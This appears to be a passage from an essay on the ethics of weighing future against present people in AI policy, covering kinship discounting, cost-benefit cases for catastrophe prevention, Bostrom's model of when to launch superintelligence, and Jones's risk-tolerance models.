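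To explain how so much good could fail to create a duty, Mogensen distinguishes reasons that *justify* an act from reasons that *require* it. Saving a stranger at great risk to your own life justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but you aren't required to take the risk. He proposes that a possible person's happiness likewise justifies sacrifices to create her but doesn't require them. Misery is different, because we have a duty not to create lives that are not worth living.

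If this is right, the happiness of future people permits the government to fund AI safety but does not oblige it to. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of the paper adds that if we choose not to work for the far future, we may have no excuse for neglecting our duties to the living. The duty to prevent misery could still require the AI safety grant if the alternative were a dictatorship under which many lives were not worth living.

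Greaves and MacAskill think this objection also proves too much. Almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any policy to limit it will change who those people are. If their well-being creates no duties for us, it gives governments no duty to cut emissions, a conclusion Greaves and MacAskill call clearly incorrect. This is a strong reply, but a critic could base climate duties on something else, such as the attachment to humanity that Scheffler describes or the rights of later people. Those duties need not grow in proportion to the number of future people.

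### Discounting for kinship

Even if the well-being of future people creates duties, we may owe them less than we owe people closer to us. Mogensen (2019) defends a version of this view in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, where δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference. In a dispute over climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5%, while fellow economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and only to allow for the risk of extinction.

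The usual objection to a positive rate is that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. *Discounting for kinship* applies the same thought to generations. We may favour the next generation, who are our children, nephews and nieces, over our grandchildren's generation, and so on as the ties weaken.

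One of Derek Parfit's two objections to using kinship in this way was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so they could not justify discounting deaths that our pollution causes. Mogensen answers that they do seem to make a difference. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but your reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child.

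Parfit also objected that kinship cannot support a constant discount rate. We owe everyone some concern, and kinship adds to it. As kinship weakens, the extra concern shrinks towards nothing but the basic concern remains, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today.

Mogensen accepts this and gives up the constant rate. The drawback is that a society may plan to favour one generation over another and later reverse the plan as its members' ties change. He thinks such inconsistency may be irrational in a single person but not in a society, which consists of different people with different loyalties at different times.

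The comparison with living strangers limits how steeply we can discount future lives. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, a life 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710, and a life 1,000 years from now about 1/3,000,000. To justify even the first weight, we would have to value a benefit to one of our own above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty and suggests the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

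He sets that floor by judgement rather than deriving it. He also says that common sense permits parents to weight their child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times as heavily as a poor stranger's, as they do when they buy an expensive present instead of giving to charity. But it does not *require* them to buy the present. A government that claims a duty to favour the living would have to accept a much smaller weight than one that claims only a permission.

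Kinship also seems irrelevant to many of these choices. Most people in Ohio are no more related to a child in Malawi today than to one born there in 2500. Mogensen responds by considering what "the world community now" should do. Suppose three children are drowning. Two mothers, each with one child among them, can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third, yet together they have most reason to save their own two. In the same way, present humanity as a whole might have reason to favour the next generation over later ones.

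Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this community and what its reasons imply for individuals. He keeps the limit on discounting even though there are no living strangers from the community's point of view. His reason is that we could discover human beings on another planet, and whether they exist should not affect how much we owe our descendants. The approach suits a global treaty better than a grant from one government. If the United States acts for its own citizens, it has closer ties to future Americans than to people who need nets abroad.

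Economists often defend discounting as a way to avoid excessive sacrifice. Kenneth Arrow inferred that with no pure time preference, the present generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. Kinship does not solve this problem, because a large enough future can still dominate our decisions even when each life in it counts for 1/500. Mogensen notes that other assumptions, such as those about technical progress, might lower the burden. But he concludes that we should be open to the possibility that we owe posterity very great sacrifices.

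### An illustration with the $1 billion grant

As an illustration, the table applies different weights to the choice between the AI grant and the nets. It assumes Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion averts the catastrophe, gives every future life the same weight, and leaves out the present people whom the AI work might save. The figures are expected lives saved, after weighting. The nets save 250,000.

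| Weight of a future life | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 10 trillion |
| 1/500 | 2 million | 20 billion |
| 1/1,710 | 585,000 | 5.8 billion |
| 1/3,000,000 | 333 | 3.3 million |

At a weight of 1/500, the AI grant does eight times as much good as the nets even on the restricted estimate, which is based on a future of a million years. They would do equal good with 1.25 × 10¹³ future people, or 125,000 years at ten billion people per century. Greaves and MacAskill cite 87,000 years as a minimum for humanity's expected future if only natural causes could end it. With a future of that length, the grant would save 174,000 weighted lives, and the nets would do more good.

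Kinship cannot justify a constant rate of 1.5%, which would favour the nets much more strongly because the weight of later lives would keep shrinking. At that rate, a million years with 100 million new people a year would add up to only about 6.7 billion weighted lives, and the grant would save about 67,000 of them.

On the most pessimistic assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill consider, the nets do more good than the grant even if present people get no extra weight. Those assumptions reduce the value of the grant by a factor of 100,000, while Mogensen's floor reduces it by a factor of at most 500. Someone defending the nets therefore has more to gain from disputing what the AI work would achieve than from claiming extra weight for the living.

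### Other reasons to favour the present

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), Harry Lloyd argues that closeness in time matters in itself, regardless of kinship. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has described the case to would save the 5,000. Lloyd suggests that people who live close together in time can influence many of the same events, and that this shared moral burden creates a special obligation. He says he does not yet know how best to define the degree of overlap.

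Lloyd also thinks the weight given to future lives needs a floor, because without one a single life today would eventually outweigh a billion lives in the far future. The intuitions he cites support giving present lives only a small extra weight. To prefer saving the 5,000, we need to count a present life just over 1.2 times as much as one seventy years away. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the median respondent judged saving 100 lives this year to be as good as saving 324 lives a century from now.

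Stefan Riedener (2025) argues that if we cared as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries, our lives would be less authentic and less meaningful. This may be a good reason for individuals not to try to care equally about everyone. It is less clear why it should affect public spending, since a government can fund AI safety without asking anyone to care less about their friends.

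Giacomo Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, bases our duties on rights. He argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons", and so have at least some rights now. If those rights are weaker than living people's, we might have to take the far future seriously without putting it first. But unlike partiality, this view would give future people a lower moral status, which needs its own defence. It would also not settle whether the weaker rights of 10¹⁴ people can together outweigh the stronger rights of the people the nets would save.

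## What concern for present people implies about AI risk

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would deprive about eight billion people of the rest of their lives. On a person-affecting view, it would harm nobody else, since people who are never born lose nothing. Someone who puts present people first therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but must weigh this against other ways of saving present people's lives. Advanced AI might save many of them by curing diseases, so concern for present people could favour either slowing AI development or speeding it up.

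The choice may come soon. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

### Safety spending for people now alive

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. They use the cost-benefit method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. For the coming century, they use Ord's estimates of a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times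 the chance of dying in a car accident.

The two authors propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, systems for detecting new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. They calculate the benefit as follows:

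- By their definition, a global catastrophe kills at least five billion of the world's roughly nine billion people. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
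- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The 0.1-point cut is a judgement that they do not fully defend. The package would still break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only Americans now alive count. But AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation does not show that the AI work would be worth funding by itself.

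The same method applies to the $1 billion AI grant, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone now alive, the grant saves 3,300 American lives in expectation, at about $300,000 each. The nets save 250,000 people, but almost none of them are American. If we ignore future people, the nets do more good when everyone alive counts equally, but the grant does more good once the government counts a citizen's life as worth more than about 53 foreign lives.

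Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a limited role in government policy. If the non-existence of future generations were an overwhelming loss, it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the living. A government might have to build sealed underground colonies, for example, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley also think it would reduce existential risk only slightly more than their own proposal, because cost-benefit analysis already supports the most effective measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

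They would instead have longtermists persuade citizens to pay for projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This is a sensible plan for a democracy, but a strong longtermist would still object to the avoidable risk it leaves in place. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, even 0.01 percentage points of that risk amounts to ten billion lives lost in expectation.

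### Bostrom's case for speed

Safety research is only one way to help people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the AI does what we intend, it could develop treatments that keep people young and healthy.

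His simplest model compares two life expectancies. Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With rejuvenation medicine, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and that the alternative is never to launch it. Launching raises life expectancy if:

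(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

In practice we could also launch later, after more safety research. Each year of waiting costs the lives of about one in 40 people now alive, so waiting makes sense only while it lowers the risk of catastrophe fast enough to make up for those deaths. Bostrom derives the best delay in years:

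*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *p₀* is the risk of catastrophe if we launch today and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m₀* = 1/40 and *m₁* = 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 10% each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, we should launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 90% a year, a delay of 1.7 years is enough. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

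The figures in the table, calculated from Bostrom's models, show how the best delay changes when the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same discount, and life after AI is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |

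Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of extra centuries of life, while the danger of dying soon keeps almost its full weight. Diminishing returns to longer life also favour waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom therefore counts each extra year for somewhat less than the one before, which lengthens the best delays. But he assumes a mild decline, which in the simplest model would lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

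He also considers the view that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. On this view, the best delays would be much longer, especially for the young, who have not yet had their seventy years. He rejects it because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government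 ban, by contrast, might become permanent or push the work into military programmes. But he notes that the leader is currently only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for a voluntary pause.

Special obligations within families do not clearly favour speed or caution. An earlier launch suits people who are old or ill, while a later one suits the young and healthy. Someone with a dying father and a small daughter has reasons to want each, and Bostrom suspects that such ties roughly cancel out across the population.

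Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He had already argued in *Astronomical Waste* that, for a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A person-affecting utilitarian, he wrote, would also want to avoid extinction, but might have to balance safety against the speed needed to keep existing people alive. The 2026 paper quantifies this second position.

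### Prosperity, longer lives and acceptable risk

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI development outright. He expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. At the current death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause, although AI could save only some of them.

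Barnett also argues that an AI takeover would threaten the eight billion people alive today rather than the whole future, since the AIs could carry on civilisation without us. This assumes that a civilisation of AIs would have enough value to replace ours. Scheffler would not accept that assumption, because he doubts that even an equally happy successor species would make up for the loss of humanity.

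How much risk the benefits of AI justify depends on what those benefits are. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. An average American now values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Once the ratio reaches ten, a 1% risk of death cancels out the benefit of 10% growth, so it is best to stop using the AI.

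If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that there is a limit to how much it can improve life, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all.

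In a second model, Jones considers a single risk taken at the start and lets AI lengthen lives as well. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction. The higher the parameter γ, the faster extra consumption loses value.

| γ | 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People who are already rich gain little from more consumption, but extra years of life are directly comparable to the years they would lose in a catastrophe. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. The case for speed therefore depends mostly on medicine. Barnett's other benefits, prosperity and product variety, justify only a small risk unless extra consumption loses value unusually slowly.

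Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. But this result assumes that the only alternative to taking the risk is giving up the longer lives for good. As he acknowledges, it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and someone who cares greatly about later generations would lose little by waiting.

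In the sequel, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI for granted and considers how much we should pay to make it safer. He starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. He assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values the average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person.

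On these assumptions, people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. If people also value one future generation as large as the present one, the best level under the original assumptions rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

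These results are compatible with Bostrom's. Someone who cares only about the living could oppose a long delay and still want to spend far more on safety in the meantime.

### What existing people want

All these calculations measure people's interests mainly by how long and how well they live. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that he also cares about future generations, a concern Bostrom's analysis leaves out. Bostrom discusses love for relatives and friends, but only those already alive. Many people also want to have children and grandchildren, and want humanity to continue after they die.

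Such wishes can count even on a person-affecting view, because they belong to people who exist. If Scheffler is right that the prospect of universal infertility would make our own lives seem less worthwhile, the living would lose more than their remaining years in an extinction. Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's risk of dying is the same. Preferences like these would lower the acceptable risk, but nobody has shown by how much. The preferences may be fairly weak, since one sample of Americans ranked extinction sixth among eight issues.

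Häggström also objects on grounds of consent, arguing that nobody should build superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient accepts the danger for herself, while a company that launches superintelligence would impose it on everyone. One drawback of requiring a majority is that dying people who would gladly take the chance could be outvoted. Still, a gain in average life expectancy does not by itself give a developer the right to risk other people's lives.

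### Harms that are already happening

Some AI ethics researchers think the whole discussion of extinction neglects present people. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said the letter focused on imagined future dangers and overlooked harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres trace the race to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies that includes longtermism. They argue that companies use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

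This criticism combines two claims. One is that the risk of extinction is too speculative to guide policy. If that is true, it undermines Shulman and Thornley's calculation as well as the longtermist one, since both depend on a real chance of catastrophe. The other is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and researchers can test part of that claim.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less worried about immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three online survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made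 people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence that worry about extinction does not compete with worry about present harms among ordinary readers, at least shortly after they see a headline. They do not measure how officials, companies and donors divide their limited time and money, and talk of extinction could still divert those resources from work on present harms.
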